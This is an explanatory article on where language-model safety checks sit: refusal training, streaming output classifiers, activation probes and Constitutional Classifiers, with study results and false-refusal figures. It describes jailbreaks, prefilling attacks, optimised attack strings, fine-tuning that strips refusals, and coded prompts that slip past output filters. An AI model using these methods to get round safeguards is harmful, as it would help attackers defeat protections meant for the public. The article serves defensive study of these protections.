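# Refusal Training and Streaming Output Filters: Where to Put a Language Model's Safety Checks

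## How a streamed answer is produced and where it can be checked

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models as chatbots and as services that other firms build into their products. Some users ask for things that no provider wants to supply, such as instructions for a weapon, working malware or a stranger's home address. Providers defend against this in two main ways. They train the model to decline, which is called refusal training, and they run separate classifiers that score the model's inputs and outputs and can cut an answer off. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) classes the first as a training safeguard and the second as a deployment safeguard, and describes how developers combine them so that a request that gets past one layer may still face another.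 By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers were increasingly using such combinations, but attackers still got through at a high rate.

What a given layer can achieve depends on when it acts, and that depends on how a model writes.

### One token at a time

A model works in tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) divides the work into two phases. In the prefill phase the model processes the whole prompt. In the decoding phase it produces the answer one token at a time. At each decoding step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far; the software picks one token, appends it, and repeats. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, then

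$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

At step $t$, the model has generated only the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$, called the prefix. A check that runs at this point can evaluate the prefix but can only predict the rest of the answer.

A model that produces 25 tokens per second takes 20 seconds to write a 500-token answer. The provider can send the answer once it is complete, which is the default in OpenAI's API, or stream it, sending each token as the model produces it. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* says streaming lets developers start showing a long output before it is complete, but warns that partial text is harder to moderate.

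The delay that matters most to users is the time to first token, the interval between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer. Streaming shortens it. In tests of a research chat tool, *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) found that the median wait for the first characters was 0.55 to 2.04 seconds with streaming and 1.29 to 3.09 seconds without, depending on the set-up, although the slowest replies did not always improve.

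The evidence on whether a short delay for a safety check would put users off is mixed. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 participants tasks to finish with a chatbot whose first token arrived after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay did not change how people used the chatbot, and those who waited only 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful than the others did. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied people who were free to leave, using 324,029 conversations on a chatbot comparison site run by the French government. There, each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points. They also found that the same stored text won 57% of its decisive votes against a rival answer when it unfolded on screen and 29% when it appeared all at once. The all-at-once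 answers came almost instantly, so this result does not directly apply to an answer that a provider holds back for checking and then releases whole, but it suggests that users may like such an answer less for reasons other than the wait.

### One request, five places to check it

A user might write, "I'm writing a novel set in a pesticide factory in the 1970s. What would a chemist do on her first night shift?" The request looks harmless, and almost everyone who sends it wants scene details such as gauges, smells and a grumpy foreman. But some pesticides are chemically related to nerve agents, so an answer could in principle start describing a production route.

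A classifier can score the prompt before the model writes anything. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) stresses that the classifier has the complete request at that point, whereas a streaming check has to work from partial text. If the classifier blocks the request, none of the answer is generated, and the provider doesn't pay for generation. But the classifier doesn't have the answer, so it gives the novelist's question the same score whether the model would go on to describe the foreman or the chemistry.

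In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) compared the harmfulness of prompts with that of the answers they drew. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven models and labelled 41,944 pairs of prompt and answer. The prompt's label agreed with the answer's label in 50.46% of cases. About 53% of the prompts were labelled "malicious", but only 8.5% of all prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one model, and only 3.5% of that 8.5% drew one from all seven. Part of the disagreement arose because many of the "malicious" prompts were attempts to override a system's instructions, not requests for dangerous knowledge. The models were also fairly small. Even so, a prompt-only check can't account for whether a particular model would refuse, so it blocks many conversations that would have been harmless.

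The next place is inside the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Refusal training changes them so that the model tends to decline or to answer in a safe form. This safeguard uses whatever the model can infer from the prompt and the prefix, and it affects every token. Unlike a filter, which can only pass or stop text, a well-trained model can write the night shift for the novelist and leave out the reaction conditions. The weakness is that the network meant to resist the attacker's prompt also has to process it, and nothing in the weights signals when the training has failed.

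As the model computes each token, it produces many intermediate numbers called activations. A provider can attach an activation probe, a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues for placing the check here because outside filters need a separate model pass and have no access to what happens inside the generating model. A probe can trigger a stop before the latest token leaves the server, but it cannot recall tokens already sent. OpenAI included activation classifiers in the safeguards for its GPT-5.6 models, where they can halt an unsafe answer during generation. Only whoever runs the model can install a probe, since a firm that rents a closed model through a programming interface never receives the activations.

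The fourth place to check is the text itself, as it streams. An output classifier scores the prefix, and an exchange classifier scores the prefix together with the prompt. In *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), the monitor runs in parallel with generation and classifies each new token. If the novelist's answer turns from the foreman to reagents, the monitor can stop the stream there, but it can't take back what the user has already received. Harmful text that reaches the user this way is called a partial-output leak. Classifiers can often detect harm early. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, classifiers trained only on complete answers reached about 85–95% of their full-answer performance (measured by the area under the precision-recall curve) after 30% of the tokens. However, those answers did not come from people trying to evade the monitor, and the researchers point out that an attacker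 could open with a harmless preamble.

The last place to check is the finished answer. A check here has all the text, so it no longer has to predict what comes next. If the provider held the answer back, a block still keeps all of it from the user, but the user has waited for the full answer and the provider has paid to generate it. If the answer was streamed, the user has already received the text, and the provider can only delete the message from the screen, record the event or act against the account. Developers who request OpenAI's moderation scores with a streamed answer are in this second position because OpenAI delivers the scores only once the full output exists.

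Providers combine these positions according to how much they trust the user. OpenAI may hold the stream for extra checks when an account shows signs of breaking its rules, and the user gets no tokens if a check fails. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that an ordinary customer whose biology or cybersecurity question triggers such a check waits longer and then gets either the answer or nothing, and that a notice about the checks does not by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation.

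### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most classifiers produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold chosen by the provider. A false positive is a harmless request or answer that the system blocks, and a miss is a harmful one that it lets through. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives.

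Mishra and colleagues tested their best classifier on 6,998 pairs, of which about 249 were harmful. It caught roughly 218 of these, missed 31, and wrongly flagged about 73 harmless answers, for a false-positive rate (the share of harmless items that a safeguard blocks) of about 1.1%. Suppose instead that only one answer in ten thousand is harmful, which may be closer to ordinary traffic. With the same error rates, the classifier would catch 88 of the 100 harmful answers in a million and block nearly 11,000 harmless ones. When harm is rare, most of the answers a filter blocks are harmless unless its false-positive rate is very low.

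Some users cause misses on purpose. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play or asking for the answer in code. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works so widely that the attacker effectively has a model without safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic about filters for streamed text, defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information.

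The British government's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined, according to AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. For biological misuse, though, one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. Protection also varies widely between providers. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of an attack differed more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both cheap to break.

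### When one sentence is enough

How serious a leak of thirty tokens is depends on the harm. A slur takes only a word and a private address only a line, so stopping the stream after either appears on someone's screen is too late to prevent the harm. In such cases, a check has to act before the text is visible, either at the prompt, in the model's weights, or on text that the provider has not yet released.

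A filter that lets a few words escape can be a poor defence against a slur but still a good one against the gravest misuse, such as help with a chemical weapon. According to Sharma and colleagues, a model would have to give a non-expert three things to make a real difference: reliably accurate information, since a novice cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one; help with the great majority of the separate problems that come up; and detail well beyond general knowledge. A paragraph that breaks off as it gets specific provides very little of this.

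The argument has a limit, because an attacker who can keep asking follow-up questions may be able to piece together a long answer from short leaked fragments. During Anthropic's testing, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

### What a designer has to settle

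Sharma and colleagues ask that a safeguard withstand universal jailbreaks, keep computation and delay tolerable, preserve streaming, rarely block legitimate users, and adapt to new threats. Leakage should be a separate item on that list, because a classifier can correctly flag a harmful answer after the user has already seen part of it.

Safety checks can be compared by how much effort an attacker needs to get through and whether one success opens the whole domain or only a single question. Other measures are how much harmful text can reach the user before a stop, both in one attempt and across many, how long an honest user may wait for the first token, and how often the stream may pause after that. Filters range from simple pattern matching to full language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the more robust ones generally need more computation and respond more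 slowly.

Safeguards also block harmless work, which a provider may have to correct after launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology.

A provider can respond to a new attack faster by replacing a separate classifier than by changing the model's weights, which requires more training and then fresh tests of everything else the model does. Anthropic introduced a new classifier in the summer of 2026, after a jailbreak of Fable 5 had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases.

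## Training the model to refuse

A language model rarely refuses requests after pretraining alone, the stage in which it learns to continue huge amounts of text. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the pretrained version of Meta's Llama-2-7B and got harmful answers to 68.6% of them. They got none from the chat version, which Meta had trained further. That training changed the model's weights, and therefore the probability of each next token.

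### How refusal enters the weights

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning. They collect harmful prompts, pair each with a good refusal, and train the model to reproduce it. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the token $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens. Each adjustment makes the tokens of the refusal a little more likely. Because the probabilities at any position add up to 1, other tokens become less likely. Suppose that after a request for burglary instructions the raw model gives "Sure" a 40% chance of coming first and "I", as in "I cannot", a 1% chance. Training might turn these into 0.1% and 98%.

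Refusal training does not delete what the model learned about locks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training only makes existing refusal patterns more likely, so the model can still produce harmful answers when a prompt differs enough from those used in training.

Written examples cover only the cases somebody thought of. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Scores can also come from written rules. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues,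 2025) describes OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, which break a policy into clauses and give the model feedback on each.

OpenAI went further with o1 and o3, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. It trained them to reason about the policy itself, a method called deliberative alignment. OpenAI adds the relevant policy to a prompt, tells a reasoning model to consult it, and records the reasoning and the answer. A judge model, also given the policy, discards unsafe results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it. After further training with reinforcement learning, the model can apply the policy without seeing it in the prompt.

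### Limiting an answer instead of refusing it

When a model is trained to either answer or refuse, its choice depends heavily on how the request is phrased. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI asked o3 twice for the same electrical specifications for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it opened with a question about how to light the charge.

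Their alternative, safe completions, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. Fine-tuning teaches the model three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer without operational detail where the policy restricts the subject, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each answer then receives a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

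$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Because the scores are multiplied, a seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. If they were added, a dangerous but very helpful answer could earn as much as a safe but useless one. To use invented numbers for the novelist who asked about a night shift in a pesticide factory, a scene with a working production route might score $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.1. A scene with the gauges, the smells and the foreman but no chemistry might earn 0.8, so training pushes the model towards that one. The user's intent still matters, since OpenAI's policy has the model decline even general information when a user states a plan to hurt someone.

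Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, identical except that one received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. They drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had a reasoning model grade four answers to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. The reviewers found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

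On malicious prompts, its safe answers also gained more than a point on a four-point helpfulness scale, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark. For a designer, the more important result is that the failures became milder. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking with safe completions, and on 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those two models differ in many other ways, but the controlled pair showed the same shift towards milder failures.

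### The case for this layer

Trained refusal adds no screening delay, because the provider can send the text without waiting for a separate check. A model that reasons about a policy before answering uses some tokens to do so, but reasoning models write a chain of thought anyway.

When the training works, the model never generates the forbidden text, so none of it can reach the user. This matters most when the harmful text is very short, such as a slur or a home address.

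The model also processes the whole conversation to answer it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests on self-harm and violence in which harmful intent is typically clear only from the conversation as a whole. A separate classifier could read the same history, but the provider would have to pay to process it a second time.

Training can give a model more than one refusal policy. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. Under the stricter setting, the model refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity help it would normally give.

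Finally, a model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training when someone downloads its weights, although further training can remove it. A filter on a company's server protects only the traffic that passes through that server, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter.

Combining refusal training with output filters helps most when the two fail on different requests. OpenAI trained the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers for this reason, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

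### The 2024 finding: refusals a few tokens deep

For several years, researchers had been finding easy ways around trained refusals. In 2024, Qi and colleagues showed that safety training had mostly affected the first few tokens of an answer, which explained why many of these methods worked.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of harmful test prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the base model, which had no safety training, was made to start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary writing that text opening with an apology usually goes on to decline. Safety training could therefore produce good test results by teaching the model little more than to open with a refusal.

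To check whether it had done so, they compared the raw and chat models at each position $k$ of a set of harmful answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{raw}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

which sums over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and equals zero when the two models make identical predictions. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the raw model would have.

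A short calculation shows why ordinary tests miss this. If $h$ is a harmful answer and $h_1$ its first token, then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can make the whole product zero by making only $\pi(h_1 \mid x)$ zero. The second factor can stay as high as before, and a test that lets the model choose its own first word will never show this.

The usual training methods teach the model little beyond opening with a refusal. When people write example refusals, they decline from the start, so the examples don't show a harmful answer, such as a bomb recipe, being broken off partway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers. Once these nearly always open with a refusal, the model is almost never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening.

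An attacker can exploit this with a prefilling attack, which involves writing the first words of the answer and having the model continue. Prefilling five harmful tokens produced harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat 42.1% of the time, and forty tokens raised this to 57.0%. The attack requires either access to the weights or an interface that accepts a partial answer, which Anthropic offered for Claude at the time. Other attacks get the model to produce a compliant opening itself. Some search for a string of characters that makes "Sure, here is" a likely opening, and others sample many answers until one starts without a refusal.

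To fix the problem, the researchers trained the model on the missing cases. They built 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off, even in mid-sentence, and a refusal follows. The refusal came at the start in half of the training draws and after 1 to 100 harmful tokens in the rest. Training on ordinary prompts as well preserved the model's other behaviour.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
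|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised character string | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little general quality, with its win rate on a standard comparison falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The deeper refusal was much harder to get around but still not secure, since the optimised strings worked almost one time in five.

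Circuit breaking, another technique from 2024, trains the model's internal activations for each token. One part of the training objective pushes the activations that accompany harmful text away from their original direction, and another part holds those for harmless text in place. If an attacker gets the model to start a harmful answer, the output tends to turn into nonsense, so the protection doesn't depend on a refusal at the beginning.

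### What later work has changed

Work since then has mostly confirmed the 2024 diagnosis and looked for its cause. *SafeThinker* (2026) describes the safety-trained model's next-token probabilities as returning, after some early step $T_0$, to roughly what they were before the training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces this to how models generate text, with each token chosen to fit the ones before it. Once a model has written one compliant sentence, it is more likely to write another. If that is right, attacks that change only the opening are one case of a wider weakness, and a model needs to be able to recover at any point in an answer.

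*From Shallow to Deep* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the model's activations at the start of the answer, where harmful and safe requests were easy to tell apart. After a forced opening such as "Sure, here is", the classifier's accuracy dropped to slightly better than chance. But when *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, the activations at that marker separated harmful from harmless text, and did so more clearly the longer the answer had run. The tokens of the answer itself carried a much weaker signal. The information about harm probably survives but has little influence on the next token unless something retrieves it. A provider could retrieve it in the middle of an answer without retraining the model.

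Newer training methods affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces training examples in a planned order and measures how strongly the trained model suppresses each token of 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, total suppression was about three times as large as with standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, it was 2.7 times as large. The method also improved resistance to prefilling.

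*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model assess the user's intent and commit to a decision before it answers. The effect of training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, so an attacker no longer has a single opening phrase to replace. But the rest of the answer then depends on the decision, and an attacker who could write both the assessment and the decision in the model's place might find the old weakness in the text that follows.

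*First Token Matters* (2026) found that in models that reason before answering, refusal can break down at the very start of the reasoning, even when the model has already detected the risk. Its fix adds a learned signal at that point while the model is running. This improved safety on harmful requests but helped less against some stronger attacks, possibly because those attacks prevent the model from detecting the harm at all.

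Greater depth does not help in that last situation. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on biology tasks, some of which concealed a hazard. Refusals depended more on the wording of the request than on the biology. A model could refuse a task with alarming keywords but accept one with a dangerous protein hidden in a data file. This seems to be improving. LatchBio, a biology software company, later ran the benchmark on xAI's Grok 4.6, the only model it tested that scored above 50% both at refusing disguised hazards and at completing routine work. Nearly all of those refusals came from the model rather than from a block by the provider. In one case, the model identified a mislabeled virus file and refused the task.

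### Removing refusals and changing them

Anyone who has a model's weights can undo its refusals with very little further training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates of the weights and to 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens. A user can also weaken refusals by accident. Fine-tuning the same model on an ordinary set of dialogue summaries raised its share of harmful responses to 23.4%.

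Recovery examples made the model somewhat more durable but did not stop deliberate attacks. A stronger defence penalises any update that shifts the probabilities of a response's first five tokens. With that penalty, the attack success rate after training on the 100 harmful examples was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can impose the penalty because it runs the training itself, but someone who downloads the model can train it without the penalty.

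Changing what the model refuses also takes more training and testing. It is quicker to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider places before each conversation. In 2025, after an update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI withdrew the update and changed these instructions. But OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that system prompts affect the output less than further training does. For GPT-5, OpenAI used further training to reduce the flattery instead. Astra's switchable boundary avoids some of this extra work, but only for policies that OpenAI had prepared in advance.

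### What refusals achieve on their own

OpenAI tests its models' biology refusals without the production filters, so the results measure the effect of training alone. The prompts come from synthetic data, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards) and real use. In the table below, the first two columns give the share of safe responses, and the last gives the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse.

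| Model | Severe risk | Dual-use | Harmless, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, models mostly reduced either unsafe responses or wrongful refusals at the expense of the other. GPT-5.4 was the safest of the four but refused three in ten harmless requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused almost none but was slightly less safe. Astra was an exception, as its unsafe responses to severe-risk prompts fell from 5.7% to 0.2% while wrongful refusals rose only from 1.1% to 2.2%.

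These prompts are much harder than those in everyday use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model write new final replies to a sample of past ChatGPT conversations. From this test, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy before any filter acted.

An outside test gives lower scores. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, built a benchmark called BioTIER with 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) explain in *BioTIER* that a model should refuse to answer 398 of them for the general public and answer the other 144, many of which are borderline. They gave each prompt to a model ten times, without attempting a jailbreak. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones.

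BioTIER counts a block by a filter as a refusal, so Sol's training may not account for all of that 66%. SecureBio tested Sol's capabilities with OpenAI's biology filters off, but it ran BioTIER later, after the model's limited release, and does not state which filters were on. They probably were on, since OpenAI compares the figure with one for Astra's "safeguarded configuration", which had a refusal rate of 82.9% and answered 95.3% of the safe prompts. Filters can only add refusals, so Sol's training alone would have produced a refusal rate of at most 66% on these prompts.

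BioTIER's 66% is lower than the 90-odd percent in OpenAI's own tests partly because the two define failure differently. BioTIER fails any answer that gives the substance of what was requested, even if the answer is incomplete, whereas OpenAI accepts an answer that stays within its policy. Also, 149 of the 398 prompts concern dual-use research that BioTIER's designers would make available to verified scientists. Neither score measures how much a would-be attacker would gain.

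The capability tests, run with the filters off, gave a cleaner measure of the training. SecureBio asked for genetic sequences that would evade the screening used by DNA manufacturers. The launch version of Sol refused outright. A variant without trained refusals found a known method that evaded one commercial screening system in the large majority of attempts, although the method would be awkward to use in practice.

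BioTIER also shows how far open-weight models lag in refusing high-risk prompts. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, and the best open-weight one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, refused 47.1% of these prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate, 96.4%, but it also refused nearly a quarter of the prompts it should have answered. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones in capability, and concludes that their safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available.

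A provider's refusal rate can change quickly without retraining. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro after a few weeks, its refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. Google had added blocks at the interface, which accounted for almost all the refusals in the retest and none in the earlier run.

Jailbreaks test trained refusals harder than direct questions do. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On high-risk biology jailbreaks, Astra refused 97.3%, compared with 5.8% for Sol. The production filters were off in these tests too. The comparison is somewhat skewed in Astra's favour, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had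 not simply memorised the attacks. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adapt over several turns.

Even so, at a refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and one success may yield only a fragment of what the attacker needs, but the risk from repeated attempts is why OpenAI also counts a model as successful only if it withstands every attack in a series. In production, OpenAI runs classifiers alongside the model, which make a jailbreak much harder.

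## Building a classifier that judges an unfinished answer

A classifier that runs alongside the model has to score unfinished answers, but its training data rarely fits that task because people and grading models label whole answers as harmful or harmless. The label for a whole answer can be wrong for its first twenty words.

### Two answers with the same opening

Suppose the novelist asks how the pesticide factory made its main product, and a developer collects two answers as training data. Both begin, "The process starts in a steel reactor on the ground floor, where". The first goes on to describe the noise, the heat and the foreman, while the second lists reagents and temperatures. The developer labels the first answer 0, for harmless, and the second 1, for harmful.

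The easiest way to get labels for prefixes is to copy each answer's label to all of its prefixes. The shared opening then appears in the training data twice, once with each label. Classifiers usually train on binary cross-entropy, a loss that equals $-\log p$ when the label is 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is 0, where $p$ is the classifier's score. For the shared opening, the two add up to

$$-\log p - \log(1-p),$$

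which is smallest at $p = 0.5$. More training cannot improve on this, because the classifier receives exactly the same text both times. More generally, if a share $q$ of the training answers with a given opening are harmful, the best score for that opening is $q$.

The score of 0.5 is correct as an estimate about the training set, but it is a poor basis for stopping an answer. Developers usually put a far higher share of harmful answers into a training set than occurs in real traffic, so innocent openings get scores that are much too high. With a threshold of 0.4, the filter would stop both answers before either contained anything harmful. A threshold of 0.6 would let both run until they diverge, but it would also delay the stop when harm builds up gradually. *Predict, Don't React* points out that copying the final label also marks generic words such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they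 begin a harmful answer.

### Running an ordinary classifier on prefixes

A developer could train a classifier on complete answers and run it on every prefix. *From Judgment to Interference* tested this with several classifiers and compared their F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags). Macro F1 averages this score with the F1 score for harmless answers.

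The largest classifier, built on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, had a macro F1 of 92.75 out of 100 on complete answers. When it judged answers as they were generated, its score fell to 78.60. It still caught 98% of the harmful answers, but it also stopped 37% of the harmless ones. The smaller classifiers lost 3 to 10 points.

Mishra and colleagues got a more encouraging result in October 2026. Their classifiers were also trained on complete answers, but kept most of their accuracy when given only the first 30% of the text. Four of the five classifiers got most of the benefit of reading the answer from its first 10%. Those four could already make a fair guess from the prompt, with an F1 of 0.53 to 0.54 before seeing any of the answer and 0.65 to 0.70 after seeing all of it. The best classifier, a version of Meta's Llama Guard 3, depended almost entirely on the answer. The area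 under its precision-recall curve was about 0.05 with the prompt alone, 0.78 after 30% of the answer and 0.885 at the end.

The two results are compatible because they come from different tests, and a classifier can rank prefixes well but still be a bad streaming filter. Mishra and colleagues scored each answer separately at fixed lengths. A live filter, which they did not test, decides repeatedly whether to stop, and a single false alarm can end a harmless answer. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, fifty checks would stop 39% of harmless answers. Real checks are not independent, since each prefix contains the one before it, but the risk still grows with the number of checks.

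### Anthropic's method: written rules and generated examples

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, train on prefixes from the start. The method begins with a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues restrict any conversation about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also restrict advice on evading the controls on such chemicals.

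A much longer list covers what the classifier should let through, such as the chemistry of soap, the colours of fireworks and school laboratory exercises. Some entries, such as "Scaling up production of agriculture" and "Developing release systems for a computer program", repeat phrases from the restricted list in harmless settings, apparently to keep the classifier from relying on the phrases alone. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

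A language model then turns the rules into training data. Anthropic uses a helpful-only model, which has learned to assist users but not to refuse them. The model writes requests in each category, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each one. Another model filters out accidental refusals, which would make the classifier worse.

Anthropic then augments the examples by changing their form but keeping their meaning. It translates and paraphrases them, varies the system prompt, wraps requests in known jailbreaks and combines these changes. A model given descriptions of known jailbreaks also generates new ones, including attacks that span several turns. Harmless material from outside contractors helps the classifier learn what ordinary use looks like.

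Larger classifiers, more data and more kinds of augmentation improved detection, although Sharma and colleagues warn that low-quality attack examples may make detection worse. To cover a new threat, a developer can edit the rules and generate new examples without first collecting real ones.

Anthropic trains two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads only the prompt and the output classifier reads only the answer, so a user could set up a code in the prompt and the coded answer would look harmless on its own. Anthropic therefore trains the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code or otherwise make the answer unintelligible without the prompt. An exchange classifier addresses the problem more directly because it reads both the prompt and the answer.

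In Anthropic's tests, the output classifier performed better than the input classifier on jailbreaks that used unfamiliar disguises. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The disguise changes the prompt, but the harmful answer still resembles those in the classifier's training data. Some disguises also make the guarded model produce odd answers, which are easier to detect.

### A score at every token

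The output classifier is a language model with an added value head, a small layer that turns the model's internal state after each token into a number $z$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts $z$ into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, given the tokens so far. The filter stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. Because the classifier can store its intermediate results, it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier tokens for each new one.

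For an answer with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ and label $y$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

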